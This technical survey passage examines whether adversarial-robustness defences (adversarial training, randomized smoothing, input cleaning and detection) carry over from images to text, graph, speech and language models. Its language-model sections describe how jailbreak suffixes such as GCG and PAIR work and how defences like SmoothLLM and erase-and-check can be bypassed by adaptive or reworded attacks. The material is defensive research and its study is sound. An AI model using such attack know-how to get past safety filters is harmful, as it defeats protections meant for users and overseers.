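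Robustness to one word-substitution attack may not extend to another. Altinisik and colleagues trained a model on substitutions chosen by an attack called A2T. On IMDB, this reduced A2T's success rate from 59.5% to 51.1% but raised TextFooler's from 80.6% to 86.5%. The lowest average attack success rate on IMDB, 41.6%, came from a method that used no attack and instead created more training data by translating reviews into another language and back.

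Both groups tested models on attacks that differed from the training attack, which is a stronger test than reusing it. However, these were standard attacks, not adapted to the defences. Li and colleagues also limited the attacker to 50 synonyms per word and a fixed number of queries, because hardly any model stays accurate against huge numbers of queries. A more determined attacker would probably succeed more often than the table shows.

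### Graphs: a flaw in the tests and a better limit

For graphs, the trainer has to search over sets of links to add or remove. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) treats each possible change as a number between 0 and 1, so that a gradient can show which changes do the most damage. The attack repeatedly takes a gradient step and pulls the result back within the limits. It then turns the fractions into definite changes, and the network trains on the resulting graph. To save memory, the attack considers only a random selection of possible links at each step.

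Before applying this method, they found a serious flaw in earlier tests of adversarial training on graphs. The training graph already contained the test nodes and their original links, so a defence could store that graph and use it in place of any altered graph it received. Attacks would not reduce its accuracy on the test, but it would be useless once the graph really changed.

The earlier defences weren't that crude, but some had a similar advantage. They trained one model on the clean graph and used it to guess the labels of all unlabelled nodes, including the test nodes. A second model then learned from those guesses. When Gosch and colleagues separated the effect of the guessed labels from that of adversarial training on the citation network Cora, most of the robustness came from the guessed labels. Adversarial training without them could even make the model less robust. All eight earlier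 studies they list included the test nodes in the training graph, so any robustness gains those studies reported are open to question.

Gosch and colleagues instead kept the test nodes out of the training graph. They also added a local limit on the attacker, usually half of each node's links, because an attacker with only a total limit can replace all the links of many nodes. On Cora-ML, a version of Cora, a total budget of 5% allows 798 changed links, while the average node has fewer than six. When the researchers trained a model on a small social network against an attacker with only a total limit, the model learned to almost ignore the links, which made it robust but defeated the purpose of using a graph.

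The table shows results on Citeseer, another citation network. The number of links the attacker may change is at most 25% of the number the target nodes have, and the local limits also apply. The standard network is the graph convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring nodes in a fixed way. The flexible network, GPRGNN, learns how much weight to give nodes at different distances.

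| Network and training | Accuracy on the unaltered graph | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary training | 72.0% | 45.3% |
| Standard, adversarial training | 71.8% | 56.2% |
| Flexible, ordinary training | 74.2% | 50.8% |
| Flexible, adversarial training | 73.7% | 70.1% |

Adversarial training raised the standard network's robust accuracy by 11 points and the flexible network's by 19, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy in either. On six other datasets, the flexible network's ordinary accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +1.7 points.

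The tests used adaptive attacks, with gradients computed through the defended network. They ran the same algorithm as in training, but for longer and with a larger budget. The gain also held against an attacker with no local limit, with the flexible network scoring 60.9% and the ordinary standard network 38.0%. Provable guarantees improved as well. However, the local limit rounds down, so the attacker can't change any link of a node that has only one. The 70.1% might be considerably lower under a rule that allowed one change to every node.

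### Speech: lower error rates but weaker tests

In speech recognition, the trainer can alter either the sound wave or the frequency features computed from it. Altering the features is simpler, but neighbouring frames normally overlap, so an arbitrary set of altered features may not match any real sound, much as an altered word vector may not match any real word. Altering the wave avoids this problem but requires computing gradients back through the feature extraction.

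Speech also needs its own limit on what the attacker may change, since two noises with the same energy can differ greatly in audibility. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) hid their changes using auditory masking, in which one sound makes another harder to hear. Their attack still made the speech recogniser output every full sentence they chose, and a study with listeners confirmed that the changes were effectively inaudible.

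Computing time is another obstacle. Some attacks on speech take a thousand gradient steps, and running one for every recording in each pass through the data would make training about a thousand times slower. This is a strong reason to train with shorter attacks.

*Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) reports one of the clearer tests of adversarial training on audio. The speech recogniser combines a decoder like DeepSpeech's with one that writes the transcript one symbol at a time. Attacks raised its word error rate to as much as 90%. Adversarial training on those attacks reduced the rate under attack to 55%, and the rate on ordinary speech fell from 18.3% to 16.5%. The model also became slightly more resistant to white noise.

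This is an improvement, but a transcript with a 55% word error rate is still of little use. The test used the same kind of attack as the training, so the result doesn't show how well the model would resist a stronger or different attack. It also doesn't show whether an attacker could still make the recogniser output a chosen phrase.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022) warns that adversarial training may not work against unknown attacks. It describes a study by Sun and colleagues (a different group from the one that surveyed graph attacks), who added examples made with the fast gradient sign method to the training data. Combined with a technique in which one network learns from another, this cut the word error rate by 23% on Aurora-4, a test of speech recognition in noisy conditions. That is useful evidence about background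 noise, but it doesn't show whether the model resists deliberate attacks. Mądry and colleagues' experience with single-step training on images is a reason to check such models against multi-step attacks.

### Language models: attacks on internal representations

The word-substitution problem is larger for large language models, because a jailbreak can be almost any text. Searching for a new harmful prompt at every training step takes a lot of computation and can never cover every possible prompt. Latent adversarial training instead alters the numbers that pass between a model's layers. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) applied this method to models with up to 7 billion parameters and tested it on backdoors and on attacks that the training had not included. The baseline was training on altered word vectors.

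*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the details of one version. Let f be the part of the model before the alteration and g the part after it. For a request x with a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ, the training solves:

minimise over θ, maximise over δ: L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖ < 6

The simulated attacker tries to make the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely, and the trainer tries to do the opposite. The attack takes 16 gradient steps and can alter the word vectors and three deeper layers. Adversarial training for images has the same min–max structure, but it uses a different loss and the attack alters pixels.

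However, an internal change of size 6 may not match any prompt that a person could write, and some prompts may cause changes beyond the limit. Only tests with real prompts can show how well the training covers jailbreaks. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) does not answer this question, because it trains and tests models on the same kind of random change to their hidden layers. Random changes also seem to be a weaker form of training, judging by Miyato and colleagues' results on film reviews.

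*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a version of latent adversarial training that needs no target answers. In tests on jailbreaks, it made models more robust without making them less useful. The tests also covered over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests, which a classifier's accuracy doesn't measure. Attackers who adapt to the defence may do better than those in the benchmark, as they did against all eight defences in the 2025 study of prompt injection.

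### What carries over from images

The principle of adversarial training transfers well from images to graphs, text and audio. Researchers have generated attacks during training for all four data types, and this has usually made models harder to fool with the attacks they tested. The main exception is training on very small changes to word vectors, which hardly helped against attacks that change actual words.

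The perturbation set used for images doesn't transfer. A limit of 8 brightness steps has no direct equivalent for synonyms or links. A poorly chosen set can leave a text model unprotected or train a graph network to ignore the graph, so most of the work in adapting the defence is deciding what an attacker can realistically change.

The loss of accuracy doesn't seem to transfer either. It was large on CIFAR-10 and close to zero in most of the graph tests, while the speech model and several text models became more accurate. Nobody has fully explained the difference. Training text models on real word substitutions did reduce their accuracy, however, so the loss can depend on how the trainer alters the input, even within one data type.

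The size of the gain is harder to compare because the attacks differed. The graph and image tests used gradient attacks on the defended model, the text tests used standard word attacks, and the speech test used attacks like those in training. Even with the same graph and attack, the flexible network gained almost twice as much as the standard one. Results for a data type are therefore not enough to predict the likely benefit for a particular model. Anyone who wants to protect that model needs to test it with an attack stronger than the one used in training.

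## Do robustness guarantees extend to text, graphs and speech?

A model that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a stronger one. A certificate proves that no change within a stated set will alter the model's answer for a particular input. Randomised smoothing can provide certificates for large networks by classifying many randomly altered copies of an input and returning the majority answer. Researchers developed it for images, then adapted it to graphs, text and speech by changing the kind of randomness or the way of voting.

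### Why random noise yields a proof

The standard version of randomized smoothing for images comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The defender starts with any classifier, preferably one trained on noisy images. To classify an image x, the defender makes many copies and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer.

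Suppose the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "frog", and an attacker then changes the original picture by a small amount δ. Most noisy copies of the changed picture could almost as easily have come from the original, so the share labelled "frog" can't fall very far.

To put a number on this, Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that would serve the defender worst, among all those that label 90% of the original noisy copies "frog". They found it with an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. This worst classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. With two classes, its share of "frog" answers after the change is:

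Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Here p_A is the original share, Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If p_A is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, a change of size 0.3 can reduce the share to 75% at worst, and the share can't fall to 50% until the change reaches 0.64. These limits are calculated for the worst possible classifier, so the proof doesn't depend on how the network works internally.

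With more than two classes, the certified radius also depends on p_B, the share of the second most common label:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64, and no smaller change can alter the majority answer.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the picture, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 therefore allows an attacker to change one number by 163 of the usual 255 brightness steps, 100 numbers by 16 steps each, or 1,000 numbers by 5 steps each. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by less than half a step. Research on attacks commonly allows a change of 8 steps to every number, which would have a size of about 12, far outside this certificate.

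Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Radius | Correct and certified at this radius | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, which lowers ordinary accuracy. The certificates are statistical because nobody can run every possible noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture and a cautious estimate of p_A, which left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Certifying each ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, while a prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

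### Graphs: separate rates for adding and deleting links

The proof relies on overlap between the random copies of the original input and those of the altered one. Gaussian noise is only one way to create this overlap. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the guarantee in a form that works with other kinds of randomness. For a graph, the defender can add and delete links at random.

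The simplest scheme gives every pair of nodes the same chance of being flipped, but in a sparse graph this can add far more random links than there are real ones. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, give the example of Cora-ML, where the average node has about six links and flipping 1% of all pairs would add about 28 random links per node. They therefore delete existing links at a high rate and add new ones at a much lower rate. The resulting certificate has separate limits for additions and deletions.

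The proof is simplest when the noise deletes each link with 80% probability and adds none. Suppose the classifier is right about a node in 99% of the random copies of the original graph, and an attacker adds three links. The noise deletes all three with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, which leaves a random copy of the original graph. The classifier is therefore right on at least 99% of those copies, or 50.7% of all copies of the attacked graph, which is a majority. With four added links the proof fails, because the noise deletes all four only 41% of the time.

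Suppose the attacker deletes 17 links instead. In about 2.3% of the noisy copies of the original graph, the noise would have deleted all 17 anyway, so these copies are just like copies of the attacked graph. The classifier is wrong on only 1% of all the original copies. Even if every mistake falls within that 2.3%, it is right on more than half of them. The same noise can therefore certify 17 deletions but only three additions.

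The measured results are similarly unbalanced. Bojchevski and colleagues report average radii for changes to the nodes' features, which record the words in each paper's abstract. With this 80% deletion rate and no additions, the average certificate covered 18.7 deleted words or 2.1 added ones. When the noise also added words at a rate of 1%, it covered 12.7 deleted words or 4.9 added ones. With a rate of 10% for both, it covered only about two of either.

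Robustness was harder to certify against changes in links than against changes in words. Added links were the hardest case, because a typical node has few links and a few new ones can outweigh them. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the graph models they tested is really robust, especially to changes in links.

The certificate does overcome the dependence between nodes, an obstacle that seemed specific to graphs, because it covers changes anywhere, including among the node's neighbours. The computing time was also modest. With a million random copies, certifying all the test nodes in Cora-ML took under 25 minutes, or about 0.54 seconds per node.

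### Text: random synonyms and other word changes

Gaussian noise doesn't work directly on words either. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) calls it ill-defined for tokens.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, instead replace every word at random with one from a set of up to 100 related words. The attacker may change any number of words, but only to synonyms from a fixed table. The proof depends on how far the sets for a word and its synonyms overlap. If "good" and "fine" have the same set, swapping them gains the attacker nothing, because the random copies have exactly the same distribution. If the two sets share 99 of 100 words, the swap can affect the answer on at most 1% of copies. For 20 such swaps, the limit is:

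q = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Each label's share can rise or fall by at most q, so the leading label stays ahead if its lead is more than 2q (about 36 percentage points). If the sets shared only 95 words, q would be 0.64 and no lead would be large enough.

This calculation covers every permitted combination of swaps without listing them, so the discreteness of text isn't a general barrier to certificates.

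Ye and colleagues used BERT to correctly classify and certify 87.35% of the film reviews in their IMDB test. Ordinary BERT correctly classified 91% of unaltered reviews but only 20.1% under the TextFooler attack. Certified accuracy depends heavily on the task, however. A smaller network reached 81% on IMDB but only 25% on Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels instead of two.

The synonym table is the main weakness. It lists words whose vectors are sufficiently similar, and the certificate doesn't apply to an attacker who uses a different list. Ye and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

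*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extends certificates to word reordering, insertion and deletion. The method shuffles words at random to protect against reordering, drops words at random for deletion, and adds Gaussian noise to word vectors for insertion. For synonym substitution, it randomly replaces words with synonyms, choosing close ones more often than distant ones.

Across three datasets and two models, Zhang and colleagues' best certified accuracy averaged 90.2%, close to ordinary models' 91.2% without an attack. But this figure has no minimum radius, so it includes texts whose certificates cover only a tiny change. For deletion, a radius of 2 covers two missing words. For insertion, the radius measures distance between word vectors. With BERT, a radius of 2 covered about 53% of random insertions from a word's five nearest neighbours but only 11% from its nearest 50, so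 inserting a less closely related word may well fall outside the certificate.

### Speech: voting on words instead of transcripts

Majority voting is hard to apply to speech recognition, although adding Gaussian noise to a recording is easy. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies of one recording typically produced 100 different transcripts. Voting on whole transcripts gave a word error rate of 27%, no better than using a single noisy copy.

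They replaced this vote with ROVER, which NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the output of several speech recognisers. ROVER lines up the transcripts by the timing of the words and chooses the most common word at each position. With 16 copies, it reduced the error rate to 20%. Also training the recogniser on noisy speech reduced the error rate to 9%, about the undefended model's rate on speech without added noise.

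Olivier and Raj then ran adaptive attacks on 100 recordings, averaging gradients over several noisy runs. Carlini and Wagner's attack could still largely force a chosen phrase, but it needed much louder noise. The attacker's noise was 27 decibels quieter than the speech on the undefended recogniser, but only 8 decibels quieter, which a listener would easily hear, on a version with stronger smoothing noise and matching training.

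The certificate for speech is much less useful than these results suggest. Because no transcript wins a majority, Olivier and Raj certify that the word error rate stays below a chosen limit. If a share p of noisy copies meets the limit, more than half will still meet it after any added sound smaller than:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p))

They proved this but didn't compute certificates for their recordings, because each would need thousands of runs of the recogniser. The formula applies to only one noisy copy at a time, so it doesn't directly limit the errors in ROVER's combined transcript.

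Even with unlimited computing time, the certified radius would be small. A five-second recording has 80,000 samples, so the defender's noise has a total size of about 283σ. If p is 0.9, the certified radius is only 1.28σ, about 47 decibels quieter than that noise. The stronger smoothing noise was itself 7 to 11 decibels quieter than the speech, so a certificate would cover only sounds at least 54 to 58 decibels quieter than the speech. The attack on the undefended model was far louder. Smoothing therefore seems to protect speech recognisers against much louder attacks than anyone can prove it does.

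### Language models and jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks add a suffix of strange-looking characters to a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly changing 10% of the characters could cut the success rate of these attacks to below 1%. Their defence makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and checks whether the model's answer to each is harmful. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority. The defence needs no retraining, but the model has to answer every copy.

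If each copy has probability α of not producing a harmful answer, the probability that the defence succeeds with N copies is:

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 to N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.4, it succeeds 37% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy would.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. The formal statement in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that k can't exceed the length of the suffix or the number of characters the defence changes.

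SmoothLLM's guarantee is much weaker than the one for images. Cohen and colleagues' image certificate covers every sufficiently small change to an input, whatever method the attacker uses. SmoothLLM's guarantee gives the probability of stopping an attack that is already known to be fragile, and it doesn't prevent an attacker from finding a less fragile prompt.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the assumption rarely holds in practice. As more characters changed, the success rates of GCG, which finds suffixes with gradients, and PAIR, which works on the meaning of a prompt, declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. The paper replaces the assumption that k changes always stop an attack with a looser one, that the attack has at most a small probability ε of surviving them. The resulting guarantee is more believable, but it depends on measurements of known attacks.

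Erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), gives a firmer guarantee without random noise. It erases tokens from a prompt in every permitted way, runs a safety filter on each version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of those versions is the original request, so the method rejects the prompt whatever the suffix, provided that the filter flags the original request. The certified accuracy on harmful requests is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on the same requests without an attack.

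The method can also cover a block of tokens inserted anywhere or tokens scattered through the prompt, but the number of checks rises quickly. For a prompt of 50 tokens, it takes 21 checks to cover a suffix of up to 20 tokens, 811 to cover a block of up to 20, and 20,876 to cover up to three scattered tokens. Running time is the main limitation, according to the paper. Filters also reject more harmless prompts as the permitted length grows, because each extra check can raise a false alarm. The guarantee does not cover attackers who reword the request instead of adding to it.

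*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a general analysis of smoothing defences for language models and proposes one that works on closed models, using only their inputs and outputs. The paper reports good results against both established and adaptive attacks.

### What the certificates leave out

Randomised smoothing is probably the best example of a method that transfers from images to other data types. The proofs for images, graphs and synonym substitutions all use the classifier's predictions on randomly altered copies of an input to bound the effect of any permitted change. None of them depends on the network's architecture, which supports the view that defences can transfer between data types. But researchers had to design new noise and a new set of permitted changes for each data type, and those sets often exclude attacks that are easy to carry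 out.

| Certificate | Changes it covers | Example of an attack outside it | Random copies per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, images | Small total change in brightness | Stickers on a stop sign | 100,000 |
| Bojchevski and colleagues, graphs | A few added or deleted links or features | Opening new accounts, or altering the graph before training | 1,000,000 |
| Ye and colleagues, text | Any number of swaps from a synonym table | Typos | 5,000 |
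| Zhang and colleagues, text | Limited swaps, moves, insertions and deletions of words | Rewriting the whole text | 100,000 |
| Olivier and Raj, speech | Very quiet added sound | Ordinary attacks with faint noise | Thousands, but not computed |

The gap exists for images too. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and describes smoothing as a guarantee against additive changes. Other researchers have certified image classifiers against rotation and scaling, but each new kind of change needs its own analysis. Certificates are therefore limited for every data type, because unnoticeable change is hard to measure.

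A certificate is most valuable when something else restricts the attacker to the changes the certificate covers. For example, a bank might verify every new customer, so that a fraudster couldn't easily open more accounts but could still add a few links between accounts. The bank would still need to show that the certificate covers more added links than a fraudster could realistically create.

Recent methods certify images with less computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a mathematical approximation, and certifies CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images almost ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. *LipNeXt* (2026) avoids random copies by limiting how sharply a network's output can change, and scales to models with billions of parameters. Its guarantees are deterministic, whereas smoothing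 always leaves a small chance of a false certificate. However, LipNeXt loses the flexibility that made smoothing easy to apply to BERT and graph networks, because it places requirements on the network itself.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle for models that write long answers, since every random copy of the input needs its own answer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies how the certified radius and accuracy depend on the number of copies, so that a defender can use fewer. It certifies models against recent jailbreaks that alter a picture, but the guarantee doesn't cover changes to the accompanying text.

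## Do input cleaning and attack detection work across data types?

Some defences act on each input and leave the model unchanged. A detector tries to recognise adversarial examples so the system can reject them, while a cleaning step tries to undo the attacker's changes before the input reaches the model. An organisation can put either in front of a model it can't retrain. Neither comes with a proof that it works, so the strength of the evidence depends on how hard people have tried to defeat it.

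### Feature squeezing and other image detectors

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, start from the idea that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers room to hide their changes. They remove some of that detail and compare the classifier's answers before and after.

They do this in three ways. One is to reduce the colour depth, for example from 256 brightness levels to 32, which rounds away many small changes. Another is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small neighbourhood and so removes isolated large changes. The third averages similar patches from different parts of the picture. For each "squeezed" version, the detector computes:

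score = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the probability of class i for the original image and qᵢ the probability for the squeezed one. Suppose a classifier gives an altered picture of a frog a 90% probability of being a deer and 10% of being a frog, and squeezing changes these to 15% and 85%. The score is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. The detector takes the highest score from the three squeezers, and on CIFAR-10 it rejected images that scored above 1.14. The researchers set this threshold without using adversarial examples, choosing a value that no more than 5% of ordinary training images would exceed.

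The detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, averaged over up to eleven attacks. It did worst against the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, catching 21% of its examples on CIFAR-10. Xu, Evans and Qi suspect that this attack makes larger changes, which survive the squeezing.

None of these attackers knew about the detector. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested attackers who did, and who searched for images the classifier would label the same with and without squeezing. It concluded that feature squeezing is not an effective defence. When Xu, Evans and Qi ran this attack on a stricter version of their MNIST detector, it succeeded 68% of the time if any wrong digit counted as a success. They objected that the attacker could change pixels without limit, and found that the attack succeeded only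 1% of the time under a common limit. But *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks got past the combined detector with very little visible change.

Varying the rounding threshold at random cut the attacker's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three thresholds at once raised it to 47%, but many of the resulting images looked suspicious.

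Other image detectors have a similar record. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of them against attackers who did not know about the detector, attackers who knew its design, and attackers who also knew all its parameters. The last group defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

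One of the ten detection methods trained the classifier to put adversarial examples in an extra class. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of examples from attackers who didn't know about it. Attackers who did know succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the properties researchers had thought typical of adversarial examples were not intrinsic to them. Early attacks produced examples with those properties because nothing in the attacks' objective discouraged them.

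### Image methods on speech, and a check over time

Xu, Evans and Qi expected their approach to work for other data types. They mentioned lowering the sampling rate of voice commands and correcting the spelling of text before a toxic-comment filter processes it.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, tested several such adaptations on audio. They rounded the sound samples, smoothed them, halved the sampling rate, or passed the recording through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it.

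The results depended on the task. With single spoken commands, rounding cut an attack's success rate from 84% to 2.1% and lowered accuracy on ordinary commands only from 89.2% to 89.0%. For transcription, the autoencoder raised the word error rate on ordinary audiobook recordings from 12.4% to 30.0% and left the rate on attacked ones at 99.4%. A similar autoencoder had worked well on images against attackers who were unaware of it.

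Attackers who knew about the rounding, the smoothing or the lower sampling rate could still get their chosen phrase transcribed 90–100% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore consider these methods ineffective, but their noise measurements suggest that rounding helped. On the audiobook recordings, rounding forced the attacker to make the noise 25 decibels louder, with peaks about 28% as high as those of the speech. Because the attack had no limit on loudness, the noise it needed is more informative than its success rate. A better attack might have needed less noise, since a small change can move a sample across a nearby rounding boundary.

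They then proposed a check designed for speech. It transcribes the first part of a recording on its own and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. For an ordinary recording, the full transcript was "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and the first half gave "then good bye said the raps". For an attacked recording, the full transcript was "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the first half gave "he goes cancer".

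The check gave an attacked recording a more suspicious score than an ordinary one in about 93% of random pairs. It can't protect a system that recognises one-second commands, because the recordings contain too little speech to divide.

Yang and colleagues also attacked their own check. Altering only the first half of a recording worked 2% of the time, and altering the halves separately and joining them failed. Attacking the full recording and its first half together reduced the check's score from 93% to about 61%, where 50% would be guessing, but only if the attacker knew where the check would divide the recording. With a random dividing point, the score stayed between 79% and 89%, so they judged the random version robust.

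Tramèr and colleagues doubted this because an attack with no limit on noise should always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the speech. They wrote their own version of the combined attack, designed to handle three dividing points at once. It produced the chosen phrase and passed the random check every time. The largest change to any sample had a median of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the defence.

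The speech-specific check relies on a real regularity, but an attacker can preserve it by aiming for a consistent beginning as well as the target phrase. The check therefore failed in much the same way as the image detectors. *WaveGuard* (2021) returned to transforming the sound and reports that, for some kinds of attack, most of the transformations recovered the original transcript with few errors.

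### Cleaning with diffusion models

Diffusion models made a more ambitious kind of cleaning possible, known as purification. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic pictures or sounds in small steps. To clean an input, the defender first adds some noise and then lets the model remove it. In the notation of Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, the noisy input is:

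xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The random noise is ε, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t rises. Suppose ᾱₜ is 0.9 and an attacker has changed each pixel by 8 of 255 brightness steps. On the scale from −1 to 1 that image diffusion models commonly use, the attacker's change is about 0.06 after scaling, and the typical noise is about five times larger, at 0.32. The model then rebuilds a picture that fits both what is still visible and what it learned in training. The attack survives if there is too little noise, but too much noise leads the model to add details that weren't in the original.

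DiffPure introduced this method for images, and AudioPure applied it to spoken commands. Both use the same formula, but the defender needs a diffusion model trained on the type of data being cleaned.

Bai and colleagues tested AudioPure on speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person. They measured the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. An attack raised it from 1.25% to 69.35%, and AudioPure brought it back down to 3.85%. Adding the noise without the denoising step gave 4.05%, while scaling the recording without adding noise had no effect. The noise seemed to provide nearly all the protection, so the researchers trained a network to choose better noise. One version adds this noise directly to the recording, and the others add it according to the diffusion formula for one or two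 steps.

The table also shows what happened when the attacker computed gradients through the defence.

| Defence | Error on ordinary recordings | Error when the attacker ignores the defence | Error under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Learned noise, simply added | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |
| Learned noise, one diffusion step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
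| Learned noise, two diffusion steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Plain noise and AudioPure look equally good until the attacker adapts. Denoising can't fully explain the difference under adaptive attack, because the two-step version of the learned noise doesn't use denoising and did slightly better than AudioPure. These figures come from one 50-step attack on one verification system. Bai and colleagues don't mention averaging the gradients over several noisy runs, a standard technique against random defences, so a stronger attack might raise all the figures.

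### When cleaning removes the evidence

Cleaning can make speech sound worse even when it can still be transcribed accurately. When Bai and colleagues ran AudioPure on ordinary audiobook recordings, Whisper transcribed the cleaned speech at least as accurately as the original. But the predicted listener rating of sound quality, estimated by a model, fell from 4.18 to 2.01. This loss may be acceptable for transcription, but other tasks depend on the details that cleaning removes.

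Purifying inputs can help an attacker as well as a defender. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies voice cloning, where people add faint noise to their recordings to stop a model from copying their voice, and the cloner tries to remove it. Existing purifiers removed much of this protection, but they also made different speakers sound more alike to the cloning model because they were built for classification. Fan and colleagues added a second stage, guided by the speech sounds in the transcript, that restored some of the lost detail and made cloning more successful. People protecting their voices found it hard to create noise that survived, even with full access to the purifier.

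Input cleaning can make an audio deepfake harder to detect. A deepfake detector often tells synthetic speech from real speech by faint traces that the synthesis leaves behind. An attacker can add noise to a fake recording so that the detector accepts it as real. A purifier trained on natural speech may remove this noise, but it may also replace the traces of synthesis with natural-sounding detail.

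Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, reduce this risk in two ways. They train the diffusion model on both real and fake speech, and they clean thoroughly only when a recording seems to have been attacked. To decide, they clean it lightly and measure how far the detector's score moves:

d = s(v) − s(v̂)

Here s is the score for "real", v is the recording and v̂ is the lightly cleaned copy. If d is unusually large for an ordinary recording, they clean the original recording much more strongly; otherwise they leave it alone. The method resembles feature squeezing but uses diffusion instead of rounding and smoothing.

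They also tested a deepfake detector called AASIST with every recording cleaned at the higher strength. Compared with the best single strength, this raised the error on unattacked recordings from 1.9% to 6.3% and also raised the error under all three attacks. When they cleaned only the suspicious recordings at the higher strength, the error on unattacked ones was 2.3%.

In the adaptive test, the attacker optimised against the whole procedure, including the decision whether to clean the input. The table gives the equal error rate (EER) for AASIST and a second detector, RawGAT-ST, under attacks with the same noise limit.

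| Defence | AASIST, ordinary attack | AASIST, adaptive attack | RawGAT-ST, ordinary attack | RawGAT-ST, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 64.2% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| Rounding the sound samples | 4.1% | 16.7% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Diffusion at a fixed strength | 9.2% | 26.7% | 9.3% | 14.2% |
| Diffusion for suspicious recordings only | 4.3% | 25.0% | 4.3% | 13.3% |

Selective cleaning still helped both detectors, but plain rounding did better on AASIST. The main weakness was the check for whether to clean an input, which caught at least 90% of ordinary attacks but only about a third of adaptive ones, because the attacker kept the change in score just below the threshold.

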